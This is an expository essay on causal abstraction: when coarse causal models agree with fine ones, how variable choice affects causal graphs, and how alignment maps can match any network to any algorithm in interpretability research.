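If we already have a complete model of a system, we don't need statistics. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does this for decision processes, which model how likely each action is to move a system from one state to another. The user chooses an effect, and an algorithm works out its causes from the model. One way to simplify the model is to ignore every feature that appears in no cause. For a delivery robot that might run out of power, this could mean ignoring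 its colour but keeping its battery level and position. Another way is to group states directly by the causes, such as "battery low and charger far away". The second way never gives more groups than the first, because it never separates two states by a feature that appears in no cause.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a looser form of grouping in a world model, a program that predicts what a camera or scanner will show after an action. Their data are ultrasound videos, and the actions are shifts and rotations. The program predicts how each part of the image will respond to an action and uses these predictions to pool the parts into two sets of six regions. It then forecasts what will happen to the regions and uses the forecast to guide its prediction of the new image.

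Over four steps, the complete system had about 9% less pixel error than a version without regions. The regions alone account for roughly 3 of those 9 points, and the rest comes from later corrections that use the regions' predicted movements. Fu and colleagues state that consistent predictions of this kind don't imply consistency under interventions. So the regions may help with forecasting without being causal variables in the sense of the causal partition.

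### Choices that come before the learning

Causal feature learning needs someone to decide what the microvariables are, which of them belong to the cause, and what the effect is. If a hospital has recorded only total cholesterol, no grouping of its records will separate LDL from HDL. The causal partition is unique once we fix the effect, but a different effect generally gives a different partition. Chalupka accepts this and rejects the idea of one true list of variables for describing the world. The method also yields only one cause and one effect, while a model with many macrovariables must also get the relations between them right.

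The definitions require exact equality, which finite data can never confirm. In the earlier exception, the horizontal bar was exactly as strong as the hidden cause. If the bar adds 0.31 instead of 0.3, the theorem holds, because the two kinds of image predict a press with probabilities 0.40 and 0.41. But we would need about 19,000 observations of each kind for the difference to be twice its standard error, and with fewer we would probably merge images that have very different effects. So although the exception has probability zero in theory, a range of realistic cases close to it can lead to the same mistake.

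If we treat probabilities as equal when they differ by less than, say, 0.04, then 0.25 goes with 0.28 and 0.28 goes with 0.31, but 0.25 and 0.31 should be apart. The clustering technique determines where the line between them falls. If effects vary smoothly, as they often do with the dose of a drug, there may be no natural place to draw it.

Under the strict definition, macrovariables exist only by coincidence, as Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge in the El Niño study. In a model chosen at random, no two images have exactly the same effect, so every image has its own cell. The reasoning the theorem uses to dismiss equal predictions as infinitely unlikely would therefore dismiss equal effects too. Chalupka and colleagues answer that a science that uses macrovariables must assume the conditions hold at least approximately. This is plausible for gases and temperature, but the support for it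 comes from physics, not the theorem.

Finally, a learned macrovariable can be unambiguous and still be unstable. With the earlier formula for heart disease, risk = 10 + 0.1 × LDL − 0.2 × HDL, the method would group patients who have the same risk. It would find the same groups if we described patients by LDL and total cholesterol, because it merges whole states. A patient with LDL 150 and HDL 50 would be in the same group as one with LDL 110 and HDL 30, since both have a risk of 15%. If both take the drug that halves the protection from HDL, the first patient's risk rises to 20% and the second's to 18%, so they no longer belong together. We would have to learn the groups again, whereas the formula in LDL and HDL would need only one number changed.

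## When does a coarse causal model agree with a fine one?

Causal feature learning handles one cause and one effect, but a variable in the middle of a chain is both. The method merged the dog's barking and growling into "alert" because a loud noise makes each happen with probability 0.4. If the neighbours complain half the time when the dog barks and never when it growls, the chance of a complaint after a noise is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A coarse model in which an alert dog leads to a complaint a quarter of the time also gives 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. But if we intervene to make the dog alert, the chance of a complaint is 0.5 if we make it bark and 0 if we make it growl. The grouping therefore works for the dog's behaviour as an effect of noise but not as a cause of complaints.

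Causal abstraction is a relation between a fine and a coarse causal model. It holds when intervening on the fine model and then summarising gives the same result as summarising first and then intervening on the coarse model. The test applies to all the variables of a model together.

### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose three people vote on a law, which passes with two or more yes votes. The fine model has a variable for each vote (1 for yes, 0 for no) and a variable L, which is 1 if the law passes. The coarse model has only L and the number of yes votes, T, with L = 1 if T is at least 2.

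Suppose we make voters 1 and 3 vote yes and voter 2 vote no. We can work out the result in the fine model, where the law passes, and then summarise it as T = 2 and L = 1. Or we can first summarise the intervention as do(T = 2) and then work out the result in the coarse model, which also gives L = 1. The two methods give the same result for all eight ways of fixing the votes, so the total is an exact macrovariable.

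A variable that only records whether at least two people voted yes is coarser than the total number of yes votes and still predicts perfectly whether the law passes. Causal feature learning would find this two-valued variable. But suppose officials hold a recount whenever the result is close, with a total of 1 or 2. The total determines whether there will be a recount, whereas the two-valued variable doesn't. So how much detail a macrovariable can drop depends on what else is in the model.

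### Exact transformations

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, define in general terms when a coarse causal model agrees with a fine one. They give each model a list of allowed interventions, which need not include every conceivable one. In one of their examples, a room has two light bulbs and a window. People can remove either bulb, but they can't reach the switches or cover the window. The allowed interventions are therefore removing bulb 1, removing bulb 2, removing both, and doing nothing.

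A coarse model is an exact transformation of a fine one if there are two suitable maps:

- The state map, τ, turns each fine state into a coarse state.
- The intervention map, ω, turns each allowed fine intervention into an allowed coarse one.

For every allowed fine intervention i, the maps must satisfy

τ(distribution of fine states under do(i)) = distribution of coarse states under do(ω(i)).

The left side intervenes and then summarises, and the right side summarises and then intervenes.

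The intervention map must also meet two conditions. First, every coarse intervention must correspond to at least one fine intervention, so that there is some physical way to carry it out. Second, the map must preserve order, meaning that if one fine intervention includes everything in another, its coarse counterpart must include everything in the other's counterpart. In the room, we can therefore remove bulb 1 and then bulb 2 and follow the same steps in the coarse model without undoing anything. Together, the conditions imply that doing nothing in the fine model corresponds to doing nothing in the coarse one, so the coarse model must also get the system's undisturbed behaviour right.

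Rubenstein and colleagues show when a causal model of averages agrees with a more detailed one. Suppose two factories pollute two towns, and (with invented numbers) each tonne of smoke from factory 1 adds 3 units of pollution to town A and 1 to town B, while factory 2 does the reverse. If factory 1 emits 2 tonnes and factory 2 none, the towns get 6 and 2 units. If each factory emits 1 tonne, the towns get 4 each. Average smoke is 1 tonne in both cases, and average pollution is 4 units in both because each tonne adds 4 units in total, whichever factory emits it. A model with only average smoke and average pollution is therefore exact, although it can't predict the pollution in either town. If the wind carried half of factory 2's smoke out to sea, average smoke would no longer determine average pollution.

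The same reasoning explains why the shop owners' total caused no problems when all prices were equal, and why total cholesterol fails as a causal variable. Rubenstein and colleagues describe diet trials that reached opposite conclusions about total cholesterol and heart disease, and attribute the conflict to an invalid transformation.

Their definition also covers models that drop irrelevant variables, and models that replace a process unfolding over time with the equilibrium it reaches.

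### Why the definition allows too much

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that exact transformations can relate models that have nothing to do with each other. One of their constructions works for any two models, say of a kettle and an election. Suppose each system is certain to end up in one particular state, and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. If we map every state of the kettle to the actual election result, and every possible election result to the actual state of the kettle, each model is an exact transformation of the other.

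This works because the definition requires agreement for only one probability distribution over background conditions. Beckers and Halpern therefore require agreement for every distribution. They prove this is equivalent to having a map from fine background conditions to coarse ones under which the two routes agree in each case.

The intervention map causes a different problem. Suppose two houses have two lamps each. In the first, lamp 2 copies lamp 1, and we can switch only lamp 1. In the second, the lamps are independent, and we can only switch both together. If we map "switch lamp 1 on" in the first house to "switch both on" in the second, the results always agree, and the same is true in the other direction. So each model counts as a transformation of the other, although lamp 1 controls lamp 2 only in the first house. To prevent this, Beckers and Halpern let the state map determine which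 interventions correspond.

They also found that a supposedly coarse model could be more detailed than the fine one. The coarse model could have an extra variable that is 1 in every coarse state that a fine state maps to, and behave arbitrarily when that variable is 0. They rule this out by requiring every coarse state to summarise at least one fine state.

### Stricter kinds of abstraction

Beckers and Halpern's τ-abstraction combines these remedies. A fine intervention corresponds to do(Y = y) if the coarse states that remain possible after it are exactly those in which Y = y. In the vote, fixing the three votes as yes, no and yes leaves 2 as the only possible total, so it corresponds to do(T = 2). Fixing only voter 1's vote as yes leaves totals of 1, 2 and 3 possible, so it has no coarse counterpart, and the coarse model isn't expected to predict its effects.

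The coarse model is a τ-abstraction of the fine one if three conditions hold:

1. Every coarse state summarises some fine state.
2. A map from the fine background conditions onto the coarse ones makes the two routes agree for every allowed intervention and every background condition.
3. The allowed coarse interventions are exactly the counterparts of the allowed fine ones.

τ-abstraction still lets us exclude interventions on which the two models disagree. An object's mass, speed and height determine its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, so by the rule above it corresponds to doing nothing in a model of the energies. But if a 1 kg object is moving at 1 metre per second at a height of 1 metre, doubling only its mass raises its kinetic energy from 0.5 to 1 joule and its potential energy from 9.81 to 19.62 joules. The energies therefore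 form a τ-abstraction if we allow only interventions that set mass, speed and height together, but not if we also allow interventions on mass alone.

A strong τ-abstraction removes that choice, because it must cover every intervention on the coarse variables and agree with the fine model for every fine intervention that has a coarse counterpart. Suppose the microvariables are the pixels of a 100-by-100 black-and-white image, and the macrovariables count the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. If all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half must be too. We can't set the two counts independently, so this is not a strong abstraction. Woodward's requirement that variables be independently manipulable therefore follows from comparing the two models. A single count of the black pixels in the area that the two halves cover together gives a strong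 abstraction.

Finally, a constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which each macrovariable summarises its own group of microvariables, with no overlap between groups. The coarse model can ignore some microvariables altogether. The total vote is an example. Beckers and Halpern also describe 99 voters who may see either of two advertisements. The coarse model records only the advertisements, the vote totals for three groups of 33, and the winner. Forcing voter 3 to vote yes has no counterpart in this model, but fixing the votes of a whole group does. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) calls constructive abstraction the most common type.

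### When the agreement is only approximate

Now voter 1's yes counts as two votes. The law still needs two votes to pass, and the coarse variable is still the number of people who vote yes.

| Who votes yes | Total | Result with equal votes | Result if voter 1 counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | fails | fails |
| Voter 1 only | 1 | fails | passes |
| Voter 2 only | 1 | fails | fails |
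| Voter 3 only | 1 | fails | fails |
| Voters 1 and 2 | 2 | passes | passes |
| Voters 1 and 3 | 2 | passes | passes |
| Voters 2 and 3 | 2 | passes | passes |
| Everyone | 3 | passes | passes |

When the total is 1, the result now depends on who voted yes. A coarse model that makes one prediction for each total does best by predicting that the law fails when the total is 1, and it is then wrong in one of the eight settings.

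Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, think that coarse scientific models are usually of this kind. The ideal gas law is inaccurate for real gases but extremely useful, and the El Niño model learned from wind and temperature maps also fits only roughly. They therefore measure the mismatch. The abstraction error is

max d(τ(fine result), coarse result),

where the maximum is over all allowed fine interventions and background conditions, and d is a distance between coarse states. The coarse result is what the coarse model gives for the corresponding intervention and background condition. If there are several ways to match up the background conditions, we use the one that gives the smallest error. A coarse model is an α-approximate abstraction if its error is at most α, and the error is zero exactly when the model is a τ-abstraction.

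In the vote, let d be 1 if the model predicts the wrong result for the law and 0 if it predicts the right one. The error is then 1, because the model predicts the wrong result when only voter 1 votes yes.

Their first probabilistic version averages the error over background conditions but still uses the fine intervention with the largest error. If voter 1's double weight applied at random on one day in ten, the error would be 0.1, but if it always applies, the error is still 1.

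A second version also averages over the ways of carrying out a coarse intervention. When someone sets a room to 70°F, one corner could be very hot and the rest freezing, but a heater with a fan makes an even temperature much more likely. Beckers and colleagues represent such knowledge as a probability for each fine intervention given the coarse one. They calculate the expected error for each coarse intervention and take the largest. In the vote, if the three ways of producing a total of 1 are equally likely, this error is 1/3.

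We could also average over all eight settings, which gives 1/8 if they are equally likely.

| Measure | Error in the weighted vote | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Worst fine intervention | 1 | A limit on the error in every setting, whoever chooses it |
| Worst coarse intervention, averaged over ways to realise it | 1/3 | An expected error for any chosen total, if the ways of reaching it stay equally likely |
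| Average over all settings | 1/8 | An expected error over many votes, if all eight settings stay equally likely |

The right measure depends on who chooses the interventions. A lobbyist who can persuade only one person, and who knows about the double vote, will choose voter 1 every time, so an average error of 1/8 should not reassure someone relying on the coarse model against that lobbyist. But someone forecasting many ordinary votes may be satisfied with 1/8, and would learn little from the worst-case error, which would be 1 even for a model that was wrong in only one setting out of a million.

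Changing the probabilities can also change which coarse model is best. If 80% of the totals of 1 came from voter 1, the best model would predict that the law passes, and would be wrong in the other 20%.

The distance is a further choice, which Beckers and colleagues leave to the user. A researcher who cares about predicting people's height can give no weight to errors in predicting their gender, and another researcher can do the reverse. In the vote, someone interested only in the number of yes votes would find no error.

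Scientists often approximate and summarise in the same model. For example, they may treat gas molecules as frictionless balls and then replace the balls' energies with a temperature. The order of these steps affects the error. If we start with an exact abstraction and then change the coarse model's predictions by at most α, the result is an α-approximate abstraction. If we approximate the fine model first, summarising can enlarge the error. For example, misrecording one ballot out of 99 is a small error in the fine model, but it can reverse the result of a 50–49 vote.

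### Learning a coarse model

To learn an abstraction from data, we have to decide which microvariables to combine and which of their joint values to treat as the same. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) describes these as two kinds of clustering. In the vote, clustering the variables groups the three voters, and clustering the values sorts their eight possible combinations of votes into four totals.

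The variable clusters must not create a causal loop. If A affects B and B affects C, we can't put A and C in one cluster without B, since that cluster would be both a cause and an effect of B.

The value clusters must satisfy what Xia and Bareinboim call the abstract invariance condition. If two fine states have the same summary, each mechanism must produce results with the same summary from both, whatever the value of the noise. This is stricter than the condition in causal feature learning. A bet on heads and a bet on tails each win half the time, so causal feature learning would merge them. But on each toss, one wins and the other loses. A model that merged them would give the right odds, but we couldn't use it to work out whether someone who lost by betting on heads would have won by betting on tails.

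Sometimes we only need the coarse model to answer one question, such as how X affects Y. In earlier work, Xia and Bareinboim therefore defined abstraction for individual questions, so a coarse model can agree with the fine one about one causal effect without agreeing about everything. They learn such models by fitting neural causal models (structural causal models whose equations are neural networks) to summarised data.

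Observational data alone don't usually determine causal effects, so the method also needs a graph of how the clusters affect one another, which is less demanding than a graph of all the microvariables. Xia and Bareinboim prove that we can answer a question about the fine system from the cluster graph and the available data if and only if we can answer the corresponding question about the coarse system with standard methods.

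### Summaries that lose relevant detail

In practice, the abstract invariance condition often fails or is impossible to check. For example, a program that compresses images usually discards something that matters. The 2025 paper's main contribution is a way to build a consistent coarse model anyway.

Their example involves two insurance companies, which are equally common. There are two cheap plans and one expensive plan:

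| Plan | Chance that a claim succeeds | Share of company 1's sales | Share of company 2's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap plan 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Cheap plan 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Expensive plan | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If an analyst records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive, "give the customer a cheap plan" is ambiguous, because the chance of success is 90% or 10% depending on which cheap plan the customer gets. Xia and Bareinboim interpret it as choosing a cheap plan at random, in the proportions that the company normally sells. This is a soft intervention, which changes the distribution of a variable instead of fixing its value. Four-fifths of company 1's cheap plans are plan 1, so the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At company 2, where the proportions are reversed, it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

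In the fine model, the company affects claims only through the exact plan. In the coarse model, the company still affects a claim's chance of success after we set the plan to "cheap", because it indicates which cheap plan the customer probably has. So the coarse graph also needs an arrow from the company to the success of the claim. Without it, the model would have to use the same probability for both companies, and the average, 0.5, is wrong by 0.24 for each.

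Lost detail can also create a link between two effects. Suppose a model includes total cholesterol, heart disease and a second disease that HDL causes. Both diseases depend on the mix of LDL and HDL, so they can remain correlated after someone fixes the total. The coarse model then has to include a hidden common cause of the two diseases. Xia and Bareinboim give rules for adding such links and prove that the resulting graph captures all the constraints on the coarse variables. They also use neural causal models to apply the method to images.

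The weighted vote shows how this approach differs from approximate abstraction. If the three ways of getting a total of 1 are equally likely, a coarse model can assign a probability of 1/3 to the law passing when the total is 1. Its probabilities are exactly right, and it treats as noise what Beckers and colleagues would count as an error.

This is a sensible way to handle unavoidable losses, but it uses the same kind of rule as Owner A used for the shop's total, so its answers hold only while the usual mix stays the same. A customer who deliberately chooses plan 1 at company 2 has a 90% chance of success, not 26%. Judea Pearl considered the general problem of predicting what would happen if someone did one of several things, when the choice isn't specified. According to *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, he concluded that any precise answer must rely on ad hoc assumptions.

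### Abstraction when mechanisms change

An exact abstraction may hold only in the present environment. If the legislature gives voter 1 a double vote next year, the total will be an exact macrovariable this year and an approximate one afterwards. To use a coarse model in several environments, we need to check that it agrees with the fine model in each. Intervening on the votes this year won't reveal the problem, because it leaves the voting rule unchanged.

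Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, propose a stricter notion of abstraction. Suppose one dial, fixed at 20 degrees, controls the temperature of two rooms. A coarse model that leaves out the dial has two separate equations, "room A is at 20 degrees" and "room B is at 20 degrees". It agrees with the fine model whenever we set the temperature of either room or both, so it is a constructive abstraction. But the coarse model presents the two mechanisms as independent when they share the dial, and turning the dial changes both coarse equations at once.

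Lorenz and Tull call an abstraction mechanism-level if each coarse mechanism corresponds to its own part of the fine model, which rules out this case. They characterise exactly which constructive abstractions meet this requirement, but leave open how many of the abstractions people use in practice do. The requirement seems attractive if we want the coarse mechanisms to be independent, as the stability methods assume.

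### Do macrovariables have to come from separate groups?

Every constructive abstraction is strong by definition. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is also constructive, perhaps with some minor technical conditions. If so, the variables of any coarse model that handles all interventions on them must be built from separate groups of microvariables.

In one of their examples, overlapping groups prevent strong abstraction. Suppose there are three switches, each on half the time. Let Y1 be 1 if switch 1 or switch 3 is on, and let Y2 be 1 if switch 2 or switch 3 is on. Turning switch 3 off leaves all four combinations of Y1 and Y2 possible, so it corresponds to doing nothing in the coarse model. But it raises the chance that both are 0 from 1/8 to 1/4. Doing nothing in the coarse model can't produce both probabilities, so the coarse model is not a strong abstraction.

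The conjecture appears to be still open. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, but these may not refute the conjecture, since Beckers and Halpern never specified its technical conditions. Lorenz and Tull also point out that Englberger and Dhami's general definition of abstraction needs a correction, and that the corrected version covers only mechanism-level abstractions. In Lorenz and Tull's own framework, if the fine interventions are all ordinary do-interventions, having a strong abstraction is equivalent to finding separate groups. They don't regard this as a proof of the original conjecture, because their definitions differ from Beckers and Halpern's.

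The equivalence no longer holds if we allow other kinds of intervention. In the heart patient example, LDL and total cholesterol both depend on LDL, so they don't come from separate groups of microvariables. To set the total to 200 without affecting LDL, a doctor would have to measure LDL and then adjust HDL to 200 − LDL. This gives HDL a new rule that depends on LDL, instead of fixing it at a constant as an ordinary do-intervention would.

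Lorenz and Tull show how to include such cases. We first rewrite the microvariables reversibly, for example by replacing LDL and HDL with LDL and the total, and then group the rewritten variables. If the two models agree under the corresponding interventions, the result is a strong abstraction in their sense. Part of their motivation is neural networks, where a single concept may be spread over many units that also represent other things, so no separate group of units corresponds to it. But the more freely we can rewrite the variables, the easier it is to find agreement, and with no limit on the rewriting, some abstractions of neural networks become trivial.

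## Do these criteria single out one set of variables?

We can describe the heart patient by LDL and HDL or by LDL and total cholesterol, and the tests so far haven't settled which pair is better.

Spirtes showed in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* that the problem is general. A reparameterisation (a reversible rewriting of a system's variables) loses no information but can give the same system a very different causal graph.

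### Two particles described in two ways

The main example is a pair of particles on a line, at positions P1 and P2. Each particle stays where it is unless something moves it. Across many such pairs, the two positions vary independently, with a normal distribution and a variance of 1. We can describe the same pairs with two other variables:

C = 2P1 + P2 and D = P1 + 2P2.

We can always recover the positions, since P1 = (2C − D)/3 and P2 = (2D − C)/3. The table shows two actions in each description.

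| Action | P1 | P2 | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting state) | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Move particle 1 to 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Set C to 4 and leave D alone | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Moving particle 1 alone requires a coordinated change to C and D, just as changing C alone requires a coordinated move of both particles. This symmetry gives us no reason to call one pair of variables odder than the other.

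The causal Markov condition looks more promising because it rules out C and D, but it doesn't single out the positions. C and D each have variance 5 and their covariance is 4, so their correlation is 0.8. They fail the condition because they are correlated even though neither influences the other and they have no common cause. (P1 and P2 don't count as common causes, because C and D are redescriptions of them at the same moment, not later effects.) The positions pass, but so do (P1 + P2)/√2 and (P1 − P2)/√2, which are also independent. Spirtes points out that a linear system with normally distributed variables always has infinitely many such sets. Once we accept that a correlation may come from our choice of variables, correlation is also no longer evidence that two variables are causally connected.

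Rewriting can also turn an arrow into a loop. Suppose A influences B, with A = e₁ and B = 3A + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent noise terms. If we again use C = 2A + B and D = A + 2B, the settled system obeys

C = D − (2e₁ + e₂) and D = (4/3)C + (1/3)(e₁ + 2e₂).

C and D now depend on each other, and their noise terms are correlated. At the time, Spirtes knew of no method that could reliably learn graphs with both features from data. Someone who happened to measure C and D would therefore have a much harder time learning the graph than someone who measured A and B.

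### Do interventions or simplicity break the tie?

Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends the result to linear structural equation models in general. If a list of variables x obeys x = Bx + e, where the matrix B holds the causal effects and e is the noise, then any invertible linear transformation y = Tx obeys y = (TBT⁻¹)y + Te. This is another linear model, with effects TBT⁻¹ and noise Te.

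The title refers to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. "Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need the date to define "green". Similarly, whether positions or C and D look contrived depends on which variables someone starts with.

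Eberhardt asks how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler causal systems, can help us choose. Experiments alone can't decide between the two descriptions, because both predict the same result for every physical action. If someone moves particle 1, one researcher records an intervention on P1 and another records a joint intervention on C and D. They disagree only over whether the action changed one variable or two. An experiment could favour one description only if we already knew which actions change a single variable.

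*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) examines the related question of how a causal Bayesian network could be a causal model of the world and not merely a mathematical object. Such a network combines a causal graph with a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. Mathematically, it is one ordinary distribution and a procedure for deriving others, each labelled with an intervention. Before we can test it, we have to decide which real actions go with which labels.

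Simplicity does favour A and B over C and D, since one arrow with independent noise is simpler than a loop with correlated noise. But it can favour another pair even more. Suppose A is the amount of fertiliser on a field, B is the yield, and e₂ is the effect of the weather, so that B = 3A + e₂. Then R = B − 3A, the part of the yield that the fertiliser doesn't explain, is just the effect of the weather. A and R are therefore independent, and their graph has no arrows. If simplicity were the only standard, we should replace every effect with the part its causes don't explain, and we would have no causal relations left to study.

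There are two good reasons to reject R, but both depend on choices we make. The first is stability. If a new variety of crop gains 4 units of yield from each unit of fertiliser, R becomes A + e₂ and an arrow appears from A to R, whereas in the original description only one number changes. This reason depends on which changes we count. The second is simplicity, because we have to know the number 3 before we can define R. This reason depends on which variables we start with, since someone who started with A and R would have to define the yield as R + 3A.

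### What counts as setting a variable to a constant?

An even smaller example shows why the definition of an intervention doesn't help. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, consider two variables, X1 and X2, that are each 0 or 1. Let Y1 = X1 XOR X2, which is 1 if X1 and X2 differ and 0 if they match, and let Y2 = X2.

| X1 | X2 | Y1 | Y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
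| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Setting X1 to 0 and leaving X2 alone leads to one of the top two rows, where Y1 equals Y2. In the new variables, this action copies Y2 into Y1, so it doesn't set Y1 to a constant. Likewise, setting Y1 to 0 and leaving Y2 alone makes switch 1 match switch 2, which doesn't set X1 to a constant.

When we say that a do-intervention on one variable changes nothing else directly, we mean that it directly changes none of the other variables on our list. Which interventions count as simple therefore depends on the variables we have already chosen. Woodward's conditions have the same limit, since we can use them to tell whether an act is an intervention on X only after we have a variable X and a list of the other causes of the effect.

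The switches also show how a variable can become ambiguous when we drop information. Suppose we record only whether they match. "Make them match" could mean flipping switch 1 or flipping switch 2, and if switch 1 controls a heater and switch 2 an alarm, the two flips have different effects. Spirtes notes that adding the state of either switch would complete the description, and that the case is symmetric, so we have no reason to prefer one.

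Rewriting the switches can also break a constructive abstraction, in which each coarse variable summarises its own separate group of fine ones. A coarse model that copies X1 and X2 is constructive. After the rewriting, we need Y1 and Y2 to work out X1, and Y2 to work out X2, so the groups overlap. The two models still agree exactly if we allow "copy Y2 into Y1" as an intervention.

### Which rewritings are harmless?

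Zaghw and colleagues then ask which rewritings never cause this problem. They have in mind methods that learn variables from data and can recover a block of variables but not the individual variables inside it. Two networks trained on the same data may represent the same concept in corresponding blocks but use different coordinates within them.

Their theorem starts from a fixed division of the fine variables into blocks, with one coarse variable for each block, and considers interventions that set whole blocks. A rewriting preserves every constructive abstraction built on those blocks if and only if it consists of two steps:

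1. Reversibly rewrite the variables within each block, without using variables from other blocks.
2. Reorder the variables, exchanging only those with the same possible values, and keep track of which block each one belongs to.

Suppose we group the heart patient's variables into a cholesterol block (LDL and HDL) and a circulation block (heart rate and blood pressure). Replacing HDL with total cholesterol changes only the cholesterol block, so it doesn't affect any coarse model that treats cholesterol as a unit. But if LDL and HDL are separate blocks, the same replacement mixes them and breaks at least one constructive abstraction.

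A rewriting that mixes blocks always breaks the abstraction that keeps every block's complete value. Even if we regroup the variables to follow their new order, we can't read each block's value from its own group. A less detailed coarse model may still work. For example, a coarse model of four switches in two blocks, {X1, X2} and {X3, X4}, might record only whether the switches in each block match. Rewriting the variables by flipping both X1 and X2 whenever X3 is 1 mixes the blocks, but it doesn't change whether X1 and X2 match, so the coarse model still works.

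Zaghw and colleagues also tried moving interventions between networks in a small simulation. They trained a reference network and ten others to compress and rebuild the same simulated observations. Six of the ten rebuilt the data too poorly to use. For the other four, they translated changes to a block in the reference network into changes to the matching block in each network. The resulting observations matched the correct ones to within a normalised error of 0.012, compared with just under 0.008 from compressing and rebuilding alone. This is an encouraging illustration, but the networks' design matched the way the researchers had generated the data.

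The theorem covers deterministic models and takes the blocks and the coarse model as given. It can therefore identify the rewritings that respect a division, but we need some other reason to choose that division.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Without limits on the rewritings, causal abstraction is not much of a test. This matters to researchers who ask whether a neural network implements a simpler algorithm. Because a concept may be spread over many units, they first rewrite the activations (the numbers a layer's units produce) with a reversible function called an alignment map. They then look for separate groups of rewritten variables that behave like the algorithm's variables.

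*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a language model completes sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", where the right answer is "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names repeat in the same order (Anna, Ben, Anna, Ben) or in reverse (Anna, Ben, Ben, Anna).

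To test the match, researchers run the model on two sentences with different patterns. They take the part of the rewritten activations that is supposed to hold the pattern from one run and insert it into the other run. If the model implements the algorithm, its answer should switch to the other name. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

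Sutter and colleagues prove that some alignment map gives a perfect match between any algorithm and any neural network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
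5. The network solves the task.

The match holds for interventions that, like the swaps, insert values produced by actual inputs. Roughly, the result holds because an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. The activations identify the input, so the map can look up the value of the algorithm's variable for that input and store it in the chosen place. When a swap creates a combination that no input produces, the map can translate it back into any spare activations that lead to the algorithm's answer.

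Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using a flexible neural network as the alignment map. The match was 100% for untrained, randomly initialised models of every size, even though these models couldn't do the task and so didn't meet the theorem's fifth assumption. Their ability to follow the algorithm under swaps must have come largely from the map. The algorithm could also be matched to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task, though less accurately than to their untrained versions.

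Findings that depend on simple maps can also disappear when the maps are more flexible. In another experiment, a small network received two pairs of items and had to distinguish cases where the items matched in both pairs or neither from cases where they matched in only one. With linear maps, the fit to an algorithm that compares each pair separately was much worse in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept the comparisons. With non-linear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer.

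### Why only linear maps?

Most researchers in this field use linear maps, which avoid the result because they can't send each input's activations wherever the algorithm requires. The linear maps in these experiments were also orthogonal, so they could only rotate or reflect the activations as a whole, which preserves the distance between any two sets of activations.

The usual justification for allowing only linear maps is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts in linear subspaces of their activations, such as directions. The evidence for it is mixed. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found concepts encoded non-linearly. The restriction is also somewhat circular, because a researcher who uses only linear maps to find out how a network encodes a concept has already assumed part of the answer.

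Training provides some informal support for the linear hypothesis. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the name task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map matched it almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, whereas the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they can't justify this formally. A linear map also sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task itself, so it may have learned some of the task too. They advise deciding case by case.

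We could also limit the maps by requiring that they work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained maps on one set of names and tested them on another, accuracy was low. This requirement seems better motivated than linearity, because a lookup table for familiar names is no use for unfamiliar ones. But the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so we have to decide how different the new inputs should be, just as we have to choose environments for a stability test.

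Requiring the map to be linear doesn't break the earlier tie either. The change from P1 and P2 to C and D is linear, and the change to (P1 + P2)/√2 and (P1 − P2)/√2 is orthogonal, which the restriction allows. Limiting the maps can rule out the result that every algorithm matches every network, but it may still leave many possible sets of variables.

### Does physics choose the variables?

Woodward replies to the translation results by arguing that physics explains why we can measure and manipulate some quantities and not others. A force on particle 1 acts where particle 1 is, so one push can move it without moving particle 2. Changing C without changing D takes two pushes, which have to move particle 1 exactly twice as far as particle 2, in the opposite direction.

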